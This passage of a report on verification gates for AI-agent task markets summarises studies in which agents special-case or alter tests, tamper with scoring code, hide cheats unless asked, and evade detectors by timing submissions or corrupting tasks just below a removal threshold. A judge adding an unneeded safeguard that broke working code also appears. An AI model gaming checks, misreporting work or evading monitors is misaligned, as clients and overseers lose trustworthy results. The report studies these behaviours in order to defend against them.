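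Actions can also look worse than they are. In a pilot with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a label based only on actions marked nine runs as false claims of success. In all nine, the agent reported changing the contradictory test. A gate that ignored the report would have penalized the agent even though it had honestly disclosed the change.

Ghosh also asked the agents for a final report that included anything the user should know, and they disclosed all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 cheats. A market can add this request with little effort, but these agents lost nothing by disclosing, and a worker that would lose its fee might be less forthcoming.

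### Telling agents about the check

Ghosh also tested whether one extra sentence in the instructions would reduce cheating. Sonnet attempted the same 60 impossible tasks under each condition, along with 30 original tasks to measure any effect on honest work.

| Added sentence | Cheats on 60 impossible tasks | Passes on 30 original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 29 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 | 29 |
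| A person will review the work | 6 | 28 |
| The session is recorded | 6 | 29 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 | 28 |

Every sentence reduced cheating, with little or no change in honest passes. Thirty tasks are enough to rule out a large loss of good work, but not a smaller one.

A notice that work is recorded might push cheating to places the agent thinks nobody is watching. To test this, Ghosh gave Sonnet an extra command tool and falsely described it as private and unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks with the notice and this tool, compared with 6 with the notice alone and 24 with no notice. It wrote none of the four cheats through the extra tool. The result rules out a full return to the original cheating rate, but the experiment had only a 41 percent chance of detecting an increase half that large.

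The plain ban worked best even though it mentioned no observer, so fear of detection may not explain the results. The worker should see any such ban before it starts, because in 16 of the 55 cheats the agent's first version already contained the special case, written before it had run any tests. The deterrence evidence comes from one model, and an agent whose owner had trained it to ignore such warnings could behave differently.

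### How partial protection leaves a route open

A protected record is of limited use if the worker can change the score or see the answers. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studied both problems in machine-learning jobs. An agent had to improve a model's score on data reserved for the final test. It could cheat by altering the scoring code or by letting the model train on the reserved data.

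One study tested two defences, separately and together. The first calculated the official score with a clean copy of the scoring code kept outside the agent's workspace. The second blocked access to the reserved data during training. A scripted attacker tried both to tamper with the scoring code and to access the reserved data, in 120 runs per condition for each of two language models.

| Protection | Scripted attacker | Ordinary agents |
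|---|---|---|
| None | Both routes always worked | Cheated in 50% of runs |
| Clean scoring code | Using reserved data always worked | No successful cheating |
| Blocked data | Altering the score always worked | Cheated in 50% of runs |
| Both | Neither route worked | No successful cheating |

Each defence protects a different part of the job. Clean scoring code will accurately give a high score to a model that has already seen the answers, but that score is a poor measure of how the model will do on new data. Blocking access to the data prevents this but leaves the agent free to change how the code calculates or reports the score.

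The ordinary agents had instructions to improve the score and no instructions to cheat. They altered the scoring code in half the runs but never tried to use the reserved data, so clean scoring code alone stopped them. A market operator who tested only these agents might conclude that the second defence was unnecessary, and an adversarial agent could then exploit its absence.

Atinafu and Cohen also report zero false positives in their benign controls, with 120 runs for each model and condition. But the control agent changed no files, so the result is weak evidence about β for a reliable agent that edits many files in good faith. The language models were also small and old, and the logging could miss files that the agent opened through a separate program.

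For ordinary agents, locking the scoring code increased the median running time by roughly 25 to 31 percent, whether or not the data was also blocked. Full protection added only about 2 percent in the benign runs, where the agent changed nothing. The busier agents triggered more evaluations and therefore more checks. If the reliable agent's costs in the invoice job rose by the same 25 to 31 percent, they would go from 7 units to between 8.75 and 9.17, and its profit would fall from 3 to about 1 even if the gate never rejected its work.

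### Which jobs suit these checks

Recomputation works best for jobs with fixed inputs and an agreed method, such as converting files, calculating totals or running a named AI model. It works poorly for research on live websites, which may change before the evaluator checks them. Hidden tests are better for software and other jobs with many acceptable solutions, provided the client can state what every solution must do.

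Protected records are useful when it matters how the work was done, for example when the client forbids outside data. They require the worker to use an environment that someone else controls or that can produce a trustworthy attestation. A worker that runs everything on its own ordinary servers can offer little more than receipts for its outside connections and its own account of the rest.

These checks can't test whether a logo is attractive or a market analysis is persuasive, but they can cover parts of such jobs, like the prices and averages in the grain-price report.

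Cost also limits what is worth checking. Repeating the whole invoice job could cost the evaluator about 7 units, on top of the worker's fee of 10. It would be much cheaper to require the worker to list the invoice number, payment reference and amount for each match. A program could then check all 500 proposed matches against the client's records without repeating the search.

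## Checking work with AI judges and panels

A market can use a language model as the evaluator for work that needs judgement, such as the commentary in the grain-price report. The model reads the submission, and often a log of the worker's actions, and returns a verdict.

### What a judge sees and what it must decide

A judge can be useful even when the result is a number. In *InferenceBench*, agents had two hours to make a small language model answer requests as fast as possible. One agent subverted the measurement and recorded a speed of 118 million tokens per second. Its server still passed a separate accuracy test, answering 122 of 500 questions correctly when the pass mark was 121.6.

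The integrity judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, inspects the final measurements, the script that starts the server and the agent's session transcript. Its instructions list forbidden acts, such as returning text prepared in advance, substituting another model or sending the work to an outside service. The judge gives one label for model substitution and another for contamination, such as training on the accuracy questions. A flagged run gets no credit for its speed. The judge flagged 11 of 180 runs.

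Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, describe a judge with an even narrower task. They simulated a financial service in which seven specialist agents handle requests such as money transfers, and then tampered with some of the agents. A judge called IntegrityGuard reads each agent's assigned task, its tool calls and their results, and its final answer. It looks for three faults:

- the agent acted on the wrong account or customer
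- its answer contradicts its own tool results
- it obeyed an instruction that an attacker had planted in its material

IntegrityGuard blocks the answer if it finds one of these faults that the agent has not reported. Otherwise its verdict is "safe". The exception protects an agent that openly describes what went wrong.

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave its judges a much broader question. One agent plans a software job, another writes the code, and a verifier decides whether the work passes. The verifier can read the full specification, the code and the test logs, but it can't run any tests. It is told to check every requirement and pass the work only if all are met. A program then grades the same work with fixed tests, which shows whether the verdict was right.

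### When the judge gives no verdict

AI judges sometimes return no verdict. Kim and colleagues used 2,025 runs to compare verifiers, and 942 of them produced no valid verdict because of software errors, timeouts or verifiers that had not finished. The paper's pass rates imply that about 350 of all the submissions conformed, and 305 of those received a verdict. The error rates therefore depend heavily on how a market treats missing verdicts.

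| Treatment of missing verdicts | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 49.4% | 6.6% |
| Count them as rejections | about 23% | about 19% |
| Count them as acceptances | about 76% | about 6% |

Counting a missing verdict as a rejection makes the gate look stricter, but it roughly triples the share of conforming work that goes unpaid. Counting it as an acceptance gives an adversarial agent a reason to make the judge fail, for example by submitting more text than the model can process.

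IntegrityGuard's "safe" default applies when the judge has read the record and found none of the three faults. Its definition doesn't cover a reply that contains no verdict. Another guard in the same experiments blocks an action if the guard's own output is malformed. For a paid job, keeping the money in escrow and sending the work to a second judge would be fairer, provided the job does not expire first.

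### How accurate three judges were

The three judges had very different results.

| | Server-speed judge | Software verifiers | IntegrityGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad work | Cheating to raise a speed score | Code that fails any of the fixed tests | Tampering by the researchers |
| What the judge can do | Inspect files, logs and transcript | Read code and test logs | Read one agent's record at a time |
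| How researchers knew the truth | Manual review of 50 runs | A grading program | A log of the planted attacks |
| Bad work that got through | 1 missed violation in 50 runs | 49.4% of failing work | 5 to 25% of attacks succeeded |
| Good work that was stopped | None in 50 runs | 6.6% of passing work | 12 to 40% of benign requests |

To test the server-speed judge, *InferenceBench* had a second model, GPT-5.4, judge every run again. The two judges' agreement was κ = 0.82. This statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

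κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both judges flagged about 6 percent of the runs, they would agree on about 89 percent by chance. A κ of 0.82 would then mean that they agreed on about 98 percent and disagreed on roughly four of the 180 runs. They disagreed mostly about servers built to produce long outputs, where an aggressive speed-up was hard to distinguish from cheating.

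Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so the researchers also reviewed 50 runs by hand, some flagged and some not. The judge had flagged no honest runs and missed one violation. The reported miss rate of 2 percent is that one miss divided by all 50 runs, whereas the false-acceptance rate divides misses by the number of violations. If the sample contained five violations, the judge caught four, so d was 0.8.

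The estimate of d also depends on how the researchers chose the sample. If it included all 11 flagged runs and 39 of the 169 unflagged ones, the judge would have caught 11 of the 12 violations in the sample, or 92 percent, and missed one among the 39 unflagged runs. At that rate, it would have missed about four in all 169, and d for the whole benchmark would be nearer 0.7. This is a rough guess because it is based on only one observed miss.

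The software verifiers' errors are easier to measure because the grading program checked every submission. The verifiers accepted 384 of the 778 submissions that failed its tests and rejected only 20 of the 305 that passed. GPT-5.4 Mini accepted 36 percent of failing work, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 60 percent and Gemini 3 Flash accepted 77 percent. Gemini 3 Flash also rejected the largest share of passing work, 19 percent, so accepting more failing work did not protect reliable agents.

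Kim and colleagues examined the false acceptances and found that some verifiers, most often Haiku, approved work without looking at the evidence. Others, most often Gemini, repeated the coding agent's claim that the work was complete. In some cases the verifier tried to edit the code instead of judging it.

These verifiers could also send work back for changes, which sometimes made it worse. In a separate test on 155 tasks, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. On one job, the verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the coding agent broke a working test while adding it. A market that lets its judge demand revisions should count this damage among the gate's harms.

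IntegrityGuard stopped many attacks but also many benign requests. When the researchers tampered with a single agent, it cut the attack success rate from 58 to 25 percent and the completion rate for benign requests from 100 to 67 percent. When they corrupted information that several agents shared, the attack success rate fell from 71 to 5 percent and the benign completion rate from 97 to 67 percent.

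Its results also depended on what the attacker changed. Successful attacks fell from 44 to 6 percent when the attacker falsified a stock price, but only from 88 to 50 percent when the attacker lowered a risk rating. This may be because a false price directly contradicts the tool results, while a risk rating is partly a matter of opinion.

IntegrityGuard stopped more good work than either of the other judges, even though its default is "safe". One likely reason is that it checks every specialist separately, and a transfer passes through five. If the guard wrongly blocked 7 percent of honest answers, and any block stopped the transfer, about 30 percent of honest transfers would fail.

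### Why the results differ

The judges faced different kinds of bad work. An impossible speed is a strong clue, and the list of forbidden acts told the judge what to look for. The software verifiers had to find any unmet requirement without running the code. Most of the failing code probably came from honest attempts rather than cheating, so their 49.4 percent does not measure how often they missed violations. In Ghosh's experiment with protected records, a judge looking specifically for cheating caught all 55 cheats.

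The methods for establishing the truth also differed. People reviewing a transcript can miss the same well-hidden cheat that the judge misses, which would make the judge seem more accurate than it is. A grading program doesn't have the judge's blind spots, but its tests may be faulty. On a subset of 57 tasks with audited tests, the verifiers' false-acceptance rate was lower, at 38.7 percent.

The choice of model probably also mattered. All the software verifiers were compact models, and a stronger one might do better. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

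People can be lenient verifiers too. Kim and colleagues ran 11 sessions in which people filled all three roles. The verifiers passed the work every time, although it satisfied only 60 percent of the checks on average. The pilot was small and used mostly hard tasks, but it gives no reason to assume that a human reviewer would fix the problem.

### When the worker's text sways the judge

The verifiers that repeated the coding agent's claims let that agent influence its own grade. An adversarial agent could do this deliberately by describing checks it never ran or by hiding instructions to the judge in its submission. An agent may also influence its grade by accident. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, cites evidence that language models favour text they recognise as their own, which could give an advantage to agents that run on the same model as the judge.

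Della Penna proposes "settlement factorization" to limit this influence. Under this rule, a worker's report may affect the client's decisions but should not affect the label that determines the worker's pay.

In one example, a client wants to move a working computer system to new infrastructure, and several providers submit plans and forecasts. A single model could read the reports, choose a provider, decide whether the work succeeded and set the payment, but a persuasive report could influence all four steps. Under settlement factorization, the system turns each report into a record of specific claims and their sources. People can still see unsupported persuasive language, but it doesn't count as evidence. The client can use all the records to choose a provider, but payment depends on evidence from outside the provider's report, such as execution logs, hidden tests or a later audit.

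Some influence may remain, and Della Penna works out how much a payment system can tolerate. The result uses four quantities:

- ε, the leakage, is the most that the worker's own report can shift the probability of a verdict, compared with a reference verdict it can't influence.
- L is the largest change in payment that a different verdict can cause.
- γ is how much more the worker expects to earn from a truthful report than from the best false one, if its report can't influence the verdict.
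- D is what the worker could gain from steering the client's decision, apart from its fee.

Leakage reduces the advantage of truthful reporting by at most 2Lε. Truthful reporting therefore remains the better choice whenever

γ > D + 2Lε

In the invoice job, acceptance pays 10 and rejection pays nothing, so L is 10. With an error-free gate, honest work earns 3 and an invented table earns nothing, so γ is 3. If the worker has no other interest in the client's decision, D is 0. If ε is 0.1, clever wording could give the invented table a 10 percent chance of acceptance, worth 1 unit. A judge biased against plain wording could also cost the honest worker 1 unit. These two effects account for the 2 in the formula and together reduce the advantage of honest work from 3 to 1. If ε is 0.2, the loss could reach 4, and cheating could pay better.

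Larger payments do not solve this problem. Multiplying all payments by the same factor makes an outside interest D matter less, but it increases γ and L together, so leakage does just as much harm.

The bound is a mathematical result and doesn't give the value of ε for a particular judge. Della Penna argues that testing a judge from the outside can't prove that ε is small when the possible verdicts are numerous and complex. The operator has to build the limit into the system, for example with differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single report can change the outcome much. Another option is to settle a random share of jobs using a reference the worker can't influence, which reduces the leakage in proportion to that share.

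Task markets can apply the idea only in part. If the client ordered a written commentary, the judge has to read the worker's text, but the market can require the judge to check the worker's claims against a protected log. The judge should still see the worker's report, since it may contain honest disclosures.

### What a panel changes

Using several judges reduces the market's dependence on any one of them, but the effect depends on the voting rule. Suppose three judges make independent errors, and each has a detection rate of 0.5 and a false-rejection rate of 0.1. If p is one judge's chance of rejecting a submission, the panel's chance of rejecting it is

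3p² − 2p³ if a majority must reject

1 − (1 − p)³ if one vote is enough

Substituting 0.5 into these formulas gives the panel's d, and substituting 0.1 gives its β. The table also shows the results when one judge always accepts, for instance because it colludes with the worker or has taken a bribe, and when one judge always rejects.

| Voting rule | Three honest judges | One always accepts | One always rejects |
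|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rejects | d = 0.5, β = 0.028 | d = 0.25, β = 0.01 | d = 0.75, β = 0.19 |
| One vote rejects | d = 0.875, β = 0.271 | d = 0.75, β = 0.19 | d = 1, β = 1 |

Majority voting protects reliable agents, but it catches more bad work than a single judge only if each judge catches more than half of the bad work on its own. This is because voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely. With three independent judges as accurate as GPT-5.4 Mini was on the software tasks, the share of bad work caught (d) would rise from 0.64 to 0.70. With three like Gemini 3 Flash, it would fall from 0.23 to 0.13.

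Letting one vote reject a submission catches much more bad work but lowers honest agents' profits. In the invoice job, with a single judge at these error rates, the reliable agent earns an average profit of 2 and the adversarial agent earns 5.

| Gate | Reliable agent | Adversarial agent |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Three judges, majority rejects | 2.72 | 5.00 |
| Three judges, one vote rejects | 0.29 | 1.25 |

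The one-vote rule removes three-quarters of the profit from cheating and almost all the profit from honest work. Neither figure includes the fees of two extra judges. If the reliable agent had to pay even 0.3 units of those fees, it would lose money.

Under majority voting, a colluding judge that always accepts halves the detection rate, from 0.5 to 0.25, because both other judges must then reject. The one-vote rule is less affected, but it lets a single hostile judge block every payment.

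*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain-based economy of agents in which two scorers look for anomalies before payment and a later stage cross-checks evidence of the worker's progress. Workers must commit their records before the evaluation begins, so they can't invent a history afterwards. Software can also freeze suspicious work if the people in charge don't respond.

The effect of a second scorer on such a gate depends on whether one objection is enough to stop payment. Suppose the two scorers err independently, each at the same rates as the judges above. If either can stop payment, d is 0.75 and β is 0.19. If both must object, d falls to 0.25 and β to 0.01. These figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements of AgentCity.

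### When judges make the same mistakes

Real judges are unlikely to make fully independent errors, since they may run on the same model, follow the same unclear instructions or read the same misleading log. Suppose the three judges share a single verdict half the time and decide independently the rest. Under the one-vote rule, d falls from 0.875 to 0.69 and β from 0.271 to 0.19. Under majority voting, d stays at 0.5, while β rises from 0.028 to 0.064. If the judges always gave the same verdict, the panel would be no better than one judge and would cost about three times as much.

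High agreement can therefore be a warning sign. Kim and colleagues asked three models to judge 285 runs and measured their agreement with a version of kappa for more than two judges. Kappa was 0.74 when the models could see the grading program's verdict and 0.07 when they could not, so most of the apparent agreement came from seeing that verdict. Seeing each other's votes could inflate a panel's agreement in the same way, which is why judges should vote before they see any other verdict.

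Low agreement doesn't show that a panel is good either. Without seeing the grading program's verdict, Gemini 3 Flash passed 53 percent of the runs, while the other two models passed about 10 percent each. The grading program had passed 14 percent. Adding Gemini to a panel would increase disagreement, mostly because Gemini is more lenient.

An operator can check whether judges make the same mistakes by giving the whole panel submissions that the operator knows are bad. Three independent judges, each with a detection rate of 50 percent, should all miss 12.5 percent of them. If all three miss 30 percent, the one-vote rule has a detection rate of 70 percent, not the 87.5 percent expected from independent judges.

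## Measuring how many violations a gate catches

An operator can measure any gate's error rates by testing it on submissions already known to violate the rules or not. The hard parts are determining which submissions are violations without relying on the gate, and finding violations that resemble those the market will receive.

### Building the test

For the invoice job, a test could run as follows:

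1. Freeze the gate, so that nobody changes it during the test.
2. Collect several hundred tables of matches from different reliable agents. A person checks each table against the bank records without using the gate, and only the tables that pass count as conforming.
3. Produce non-conforming tables by altering copies of the good ones and by letting agents cheat. Record what is wrong with each table before the gate sees it.
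4. Mix the two sets, remove the labels and run the gate. Record every result, including the cases where the gate gives no verdict.
5. Report d and β separately, each with its number of submissions and an interval, and break d down by type of cheating.

Bad work can come from several sources, and a test that uses only one of them will have gaps.

| Source of bad work | What it shows | What it can miss |
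|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents doing real jobs | How the gate handles mistakes and shortcuts that arise without prompting | Rare or deliberate cheating |
| Scripted cheats | Whether the gate stops a known method | Every other method |
| Adaptive adversaries, who study the gate and try again | How the gate performs against someone who wants to beat it | How often workers make such attempts |

The conforming submissions need variety too. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six gate defects by hand and compared them with each gate's documentation. The documentation covered three of the four defects that made gates too lenient, but neither of the two that made them too strict. For example, one gate for software change notes rejected a legitimate symbol that marks a major change. Developers think about the bad work a gate might miss, but have little reason to think of valid work in an unfamiliar form.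 Six cases can't establish a rate, but they are a reason to collect conforming work from people who did not build the gate.

### How a test becomes circular

Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that it is circular for developers to test a gate on bad submissions they wrote themselves. The submissions are based on the same ideas about failure as the gate, so a perfect score shows only that the developer was consistent.

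They tried to avoid this problem when testing gates from a catalogue of 69 automated jobs, such as checking legal citations and balancing a ledger. They took finished work that each gate had accepted and used a program to damage copies of it in simple ways, such as emptying a file. The program had no access to the gates. Each label came from the type of edit, so a gate's verdict could not affect which submissions counted as bad.

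Simple edits can't produce subtle defects, so the researchers also told five AI agents the purpose of a job without showing them its gate. The agents wrote changes that literally met the requirement but defeated its purpose. One change kept a required heading in a contract but reversed the obligation beneath it.

These tests exposed 47 defects in gates that had already passed review. The ledger gate, for example, required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so a worker could have passed by deleting all the transactions.

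After the repairs, the gates rejected all 171 of the program's damaged copies, but the same kinds of damage had guided the repairs. The researchers therefore froze the gates and tested them on a new kind of damage, which kept a file's structure but removed its content, leaving, for instance, a document with headings and no text. The gates accepted 14 of these 60 submissions, so their detection rate was 77 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 65 to 86 percent. An operator who has repaired a gate after a test needs new kinds of bad work to measure it again, because more examples of the old kinds will mostly show that the repairs worked.

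Mistakes in counting can also make a gate look better than it is. At one stage, 84 of 233 submissions produced no verdict and dropped out of the calculation. The rest showed no false acceptances, partly because many of the difficult cases were gone. An operator could also distort the results by discarding bad submissions that the gate accepted, on the assumption that they can't be very bad. Any gate would then have a detection rate of 100 percent.

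Wrong labels can instead make a gate seem to miss more violations than it does. The new test at first seemed to show 21 false acceptances, but the researchers checked all of them and found that seven were mislabeled. One job required test code with no fixed delays. The program had removed the code along with its delays, so the gate was right to accept the result.

Measuring a false-rejection rate also requires conforming submissions. All 38 changes by the AI agents were meant to be bad, so the researchers reported the false-rejection rate for that set as "not measured" rather than zero.

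### Both error rates in 229 customer-service episodes

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) provides enough data to calculate both rates. The agents in the study handled returns, exchanges and order changes for a simulated retailer. Before the gate ran, a scoring program hidden from the agents determined whether each task had the correct outcome.

The gate was an AI judge that used the same model as the worker. It read at most the last eight messages of the conversation, each cut to 300 characters. It could not look at the retailer's database, so it had to decide from those messages whether the work was complete. It added less than one cent to the cost of an episode.

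| | Gate rejected | Gate did not reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conforming** | 16 | 76 | 92 |
| **Non-conforming** | 83 | 54 | 137 |
| **Total** | 99 | 130 | 229 |

The two rates are

d = 83 / 137 = 60.6%

β = 16 / 92 = 17.4%

Conforming work made up 40.2 percent of all episodes (92 of 229) and 58.5 percent of those the gate did not reject (76 of 130). Six of the 54 bad episodes the gate did not reject had ended without the agent claiming to be finished, so a market would have had no reason to pay for them. Excluding those six raises the conforming share to 61.3 percent.

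An interval shows how far each rate could be from its true value because of chance. Wilson's formula, which Bhardwaj and colleagues also use, works well for small samples and for rates near zero. For an observed rate p in n submissions, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. It gives 52 to 68 percent for d and 11 to 26 percent for β. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats the episodes as independent. In fact, they came from six models that attempted the same 16 tasks up to three times each. If one task is unusually easy to judge, it affects many episodes at once. In their main comparisons, Zhang and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks rather than single episodes.

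These were ordinary agents with no instructions to cheat, so the gate's detection rate for deliberate violations could be quite different.

The pooled rate also conceals large differences between workers. The paper's results for each model imply the following counts.

| Worker and judge | Conforming episodes | Bad episodes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 of 48 | 2 of 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 of 42 | 6 of 16 |
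| GLM-4-Air | 24 of 48 | 15 of 24 |
| Claude Haiku | 4 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 4 of 33 | 25 of 29 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 4 of 48 | 29 of 44 |

The two DeepSeek models did the best work, but the gate caught only 8 of their 34 bad episodes (24 percent). It caught 74 percent of the bad episodes from the two weakest models, which produced more than half of the total. Better workers may make mistakes that are harder to see, or the DeepSeek models may be more lenient judges. The data can't separate these explanations, because each model judged its own work. Either way, d might be well below 60 percent in a market that attracted better workers and kept this gate.

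Results can also change with the type of job. In a smaller test with airline bookings, the gate rejected 25 of 41 bad episodes, again 61 percent, but it also rejected 7 of 17 conforming ones, a β of 41 percent. With so few episodes, the interval for that β is 22 to 64 percent, so it is unclear how much worse the gate was on airline work. An operator should still measure β on each type of job rather than carry it over from another.

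### The same gate in a more honest market

Most of the work in the retail test was bad, so most rejections were correct. This would change in a market with mostly conforming work, even if d and β stayed the same. If v is the share of submissions that are non-conforming, the share of rejections that hit conforming work is

(1 − v)β / [(1 − v)β + vd]

The table applies the retail gate's two rates to 1,000 submissions.

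| Non-conforming share | Bad work rejected | Good work rejected | Rejections that are wrong | Conforming share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.8% (as in the test) | 362 | 70 | 16% | 58.5% |
| 20% | 121 | 139 | 53% | 89.3% |
| 5% | 30 | 165 | 85% | 97.6% |

If only 5 percent of the submissions are bad, the gate rejects about 195, of which about 165 are conforming. It rejects more than five conforming submissions for each bad one, and it raises the conforming share of accepted work by less than three percentage points. For this gate, wrong rejections outnumber correct ones whenever fewer than about 22 percent of submissions are bad.

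An operator therefore can't judge a gate by the share of its rejections that are correct, since that share depends on who uses the market. The operator can measure d and β on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad submissions, but must then combine those rates with an estimate of the share of bad work in the market. The calculation assumes that d and β stay fixed as the mix of workers changes, and the differences between models in the retail test suggest that they may not.

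### Why fixed attacks overstate detection

Ghosh's fixed rules caught a much larger share of scripted cheats than of cheats that agents devised themselves. An adversary that studies the gate could lower the detection rate further.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) describes what such an adversary would want in a network where each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another agent. A malicious agent may want the client to receive a wrong answer, but it also wants to avoid suspicion. It can try to have an honest agent deliver the wrong answer and take the blame. It can also keep its running time and pattern of delegation within the range of honest agents. If it aims to run up the client's costs, it may leave the final answer correct, and checking the answer will then not reveal the attack.

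A fixed attack does not adapt to look like honest work. Suppose a scripted cheat in the invoice job returns its invented table within two seconds, while honest work takes ten minutes. A gate that rejects very fast submissions would catch every scripted cheat, and its measured d would be 100 percent. An adversary that noticed the rule could wait before submitting, so the test would only have measured how well the gate detects this script's fast submissions.

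The operator can test for adaptation by giving independent testers the gate's rules, its past verdicts and a fixed number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because, as Bhardwaj and colleagues note, small chances add up when workers can retry against the same gate. If a gate catches 90 percent of violations and each attempt is independent, a worker with ten attempts has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because testers learn from each rejection, so the operator should measure and report how often testers succeed within the limit.

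Some published detection figures can't serve as a gate's d. Laws and colleagues report that their auditor detected 98 percent of attacks and blamed the right agent, but the language model in the auditor assumes that an attack has occurred and has to name the culprit. That is useful for investigating a suspicious job. A gate has the harder task of deciding whether anything is wrong.

### What small samples hide

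A test with no errors can still leave a lot of uncertainty. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) simulated a network with 19 honest agents and three malicious ones. The malicious agents behaved well for 29 rounds, then began to corrupt 100, 70 and 60 percent of their work, respectively. The system scored each task from 0 to 1 for signs of trouble, such as failure, poor quality or lateness. It permanently removed an agent when the average score over its last five tasks reached 0.65.

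The system removed all three malicious agents, after 2, 11 and 20 rounds of attack, and it removed none of the honest ones. But if its true false-removal rate were 15 percent, the chance of seeing no errors among 19 honest agents would still be about 5 percent:

(1 − 0.15)¹⁹ ≈ 0.05

At 95 percent confidence, the result can't rule out a true rate of up to about 15 percent. The simulation's 150 rounds don't fix this, because they follow the same 19 agents. Three successes out of three are even weaker evidence, because the true detection rate could be as low as 37 percent.

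The error-free record also depended on the threshold. In separate simulations, Kumal and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.35 cut the average delay before detection to 7.3 rounds but removed 13.2 percent of honest agents. Thresholds of 0.55 or higher produced no false removals, but the delay rose to as much as 15.7 rounds.

Kumal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that none of the malicious agents adapted to the system. An agent that did adapt could avoid removal by corrupting exactly three of every five tasks in a fixed rotation. If those tasks scored 1 and its honest tasks scored 0, its average would stay at 0.6, below the threshold for removal, although its falling reputation could bring it less work. The simulated agent that corrupted 60 percent of its tasks did not plan around the threshold.

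DART's results also show why a detection rate should specify whether it counts agents, tasks or outputs. The system removed every malicious agent and kept 99.3 percent of corrupted outputs out of later work, but its immediate check flagged only 21.9 percent of malicious tasks. Any of these figures could be reported as "the detection rate", but for a gate that pays per submission, the relevant figure is the share of violating submissions it catches.

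The required sample size depends on the precision the operator wants. If a gate rejects none of n conforming submissions, the upper limit for β is roughly 3/n, so showing that β is below 2 percent takes about 150 conforming submissions with no rejections. Measuring a d of around 60 percent to within five points takes about 370 bad submissions. These should be different submissions from different workers, since repeating one case adds little information.

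### Violations caught, deterred and remaining

A gate can reduce the violations a client pays for by catching them or by discouraging workers from submitting them. Violations the gate misses remain in the accepted work. The numbers caught, discouraged and missed can move in different directions, so an operator needs to measure each one.

The retail test makes the separation possible because it had a comparison group with no gate, but it covers bad work in general, not only violations.

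| Bad work presented as finished | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|
| Comparison group, no gate | 58.3% |
| Gated group, before the verdicts | 57.2% |
| Gated group, after the verdicts | 21.0% |

The gate caught bad work in 36.2 percent of all episodes. Before any verdict, the groups' rates of bad work differed by only 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The agents had little reason to behave differently, because the gate ran after the work was over and gave them no second attempt. The bad work that the gate missed made up 21 percent of all episodes but 39 percent of the accepted ones (48 of 124). The second figure is the one that matters to a client deciding whether to rely on accepted work.

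Catching bad work does not always prevent the harm it does. The retail agents could issue refunds and cancel orders during an episode, and rejecting their work later did not reverse those actions.

In a running market, the number of violations caught can be misleading. Suppose workers submit 200 violations per 1,000 jobs before the market introduces a gate. The table shows two invented outcomes.

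| | Submitted | Caught | Deterred | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers cheat less | 80 | 48 | 120 | 32 |
| Workers hide their cheating better | 200 | 48 | 0 | 152 |

The gate catches 48 violations in both cases. In the first, d is 60 percent and most of the cheating has stopped. In the second, workers have learned to evade the gate, d has fallen to 24 percent, and clients pay for nearly five times as many violations. A fall in the number caught is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that workers are cheating less or evading the gate more successfully.

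To estimate how many violations the gate missed, the operator can examine a random sample of accepted submissions with a stronger check, since the gate would just accept them again. If the gate makes no false rejections, a sample of 200 would contain about 7 violations in the first case and 32 in the second.

Measuring deterrence requires comparing workers who expect the gate with workers who do not, as in Ghosh's test of warnings, and applying the same strong check to both groups. A market operator could announce the gate for a random selection of jobs and compare how many violations workers submit with and without the announcement.

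## What false rejections cost reliable agents

Gates often reject good work because they test for something the acceptance terms never required. A worker can't guard against this, since it has already done what the client asked.

### Checks that reject everything

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested checks written by 19 language models for 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or fixing a software bug. For each task, a model received the instructions and environment that a worker would get, and wrote a program to accept or reject finished work. The researchers then ran these programs on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions that the models had not seen. Many of the valid solutions differed in appearance or method, because a fair check has to accept every solution that meets the terms.

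Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they rejected 79.2 to 96.3 percent of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1 to 70.2 percent of the valid ones. Even the programs from GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, failed to accept about a third of the valid solutions. Crashes and timeouts caused some of these failures, but for every model most were explicit rejections.

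A minority of programs caused most of the false rejections. In stored results for nine of the models, programs that rejected every solution to their task caused 87.9 to 96.0 percent of all false rejections. In a separate set of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote 222 programs under each of four settings, and about a third of them rejected every solution.

An operator who tests a checking program only on invalid work will not notice if it also rejects valid work. For a task about cancelling a booking, Yin and colleagues compared two programs that each rejected all 20 invalid solutions. One accepted all seven valid solutions, while the other accepted none because it required the raw record of the agent's actions to be in a particular data format.

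The researchers also read the code of 16 faulty programs and traced their false rejections to ordinary mistakes, in which the programs enforced conditions that the tasks did not contain.

| Job | Condition the program added | Valid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Handle a credit-card request | A list of permitted tools that left out a permitted lookup | 9 of 9 |
| Process an order with three office items | A keyword list that did not count headphones as an office item | 9 of 9 |
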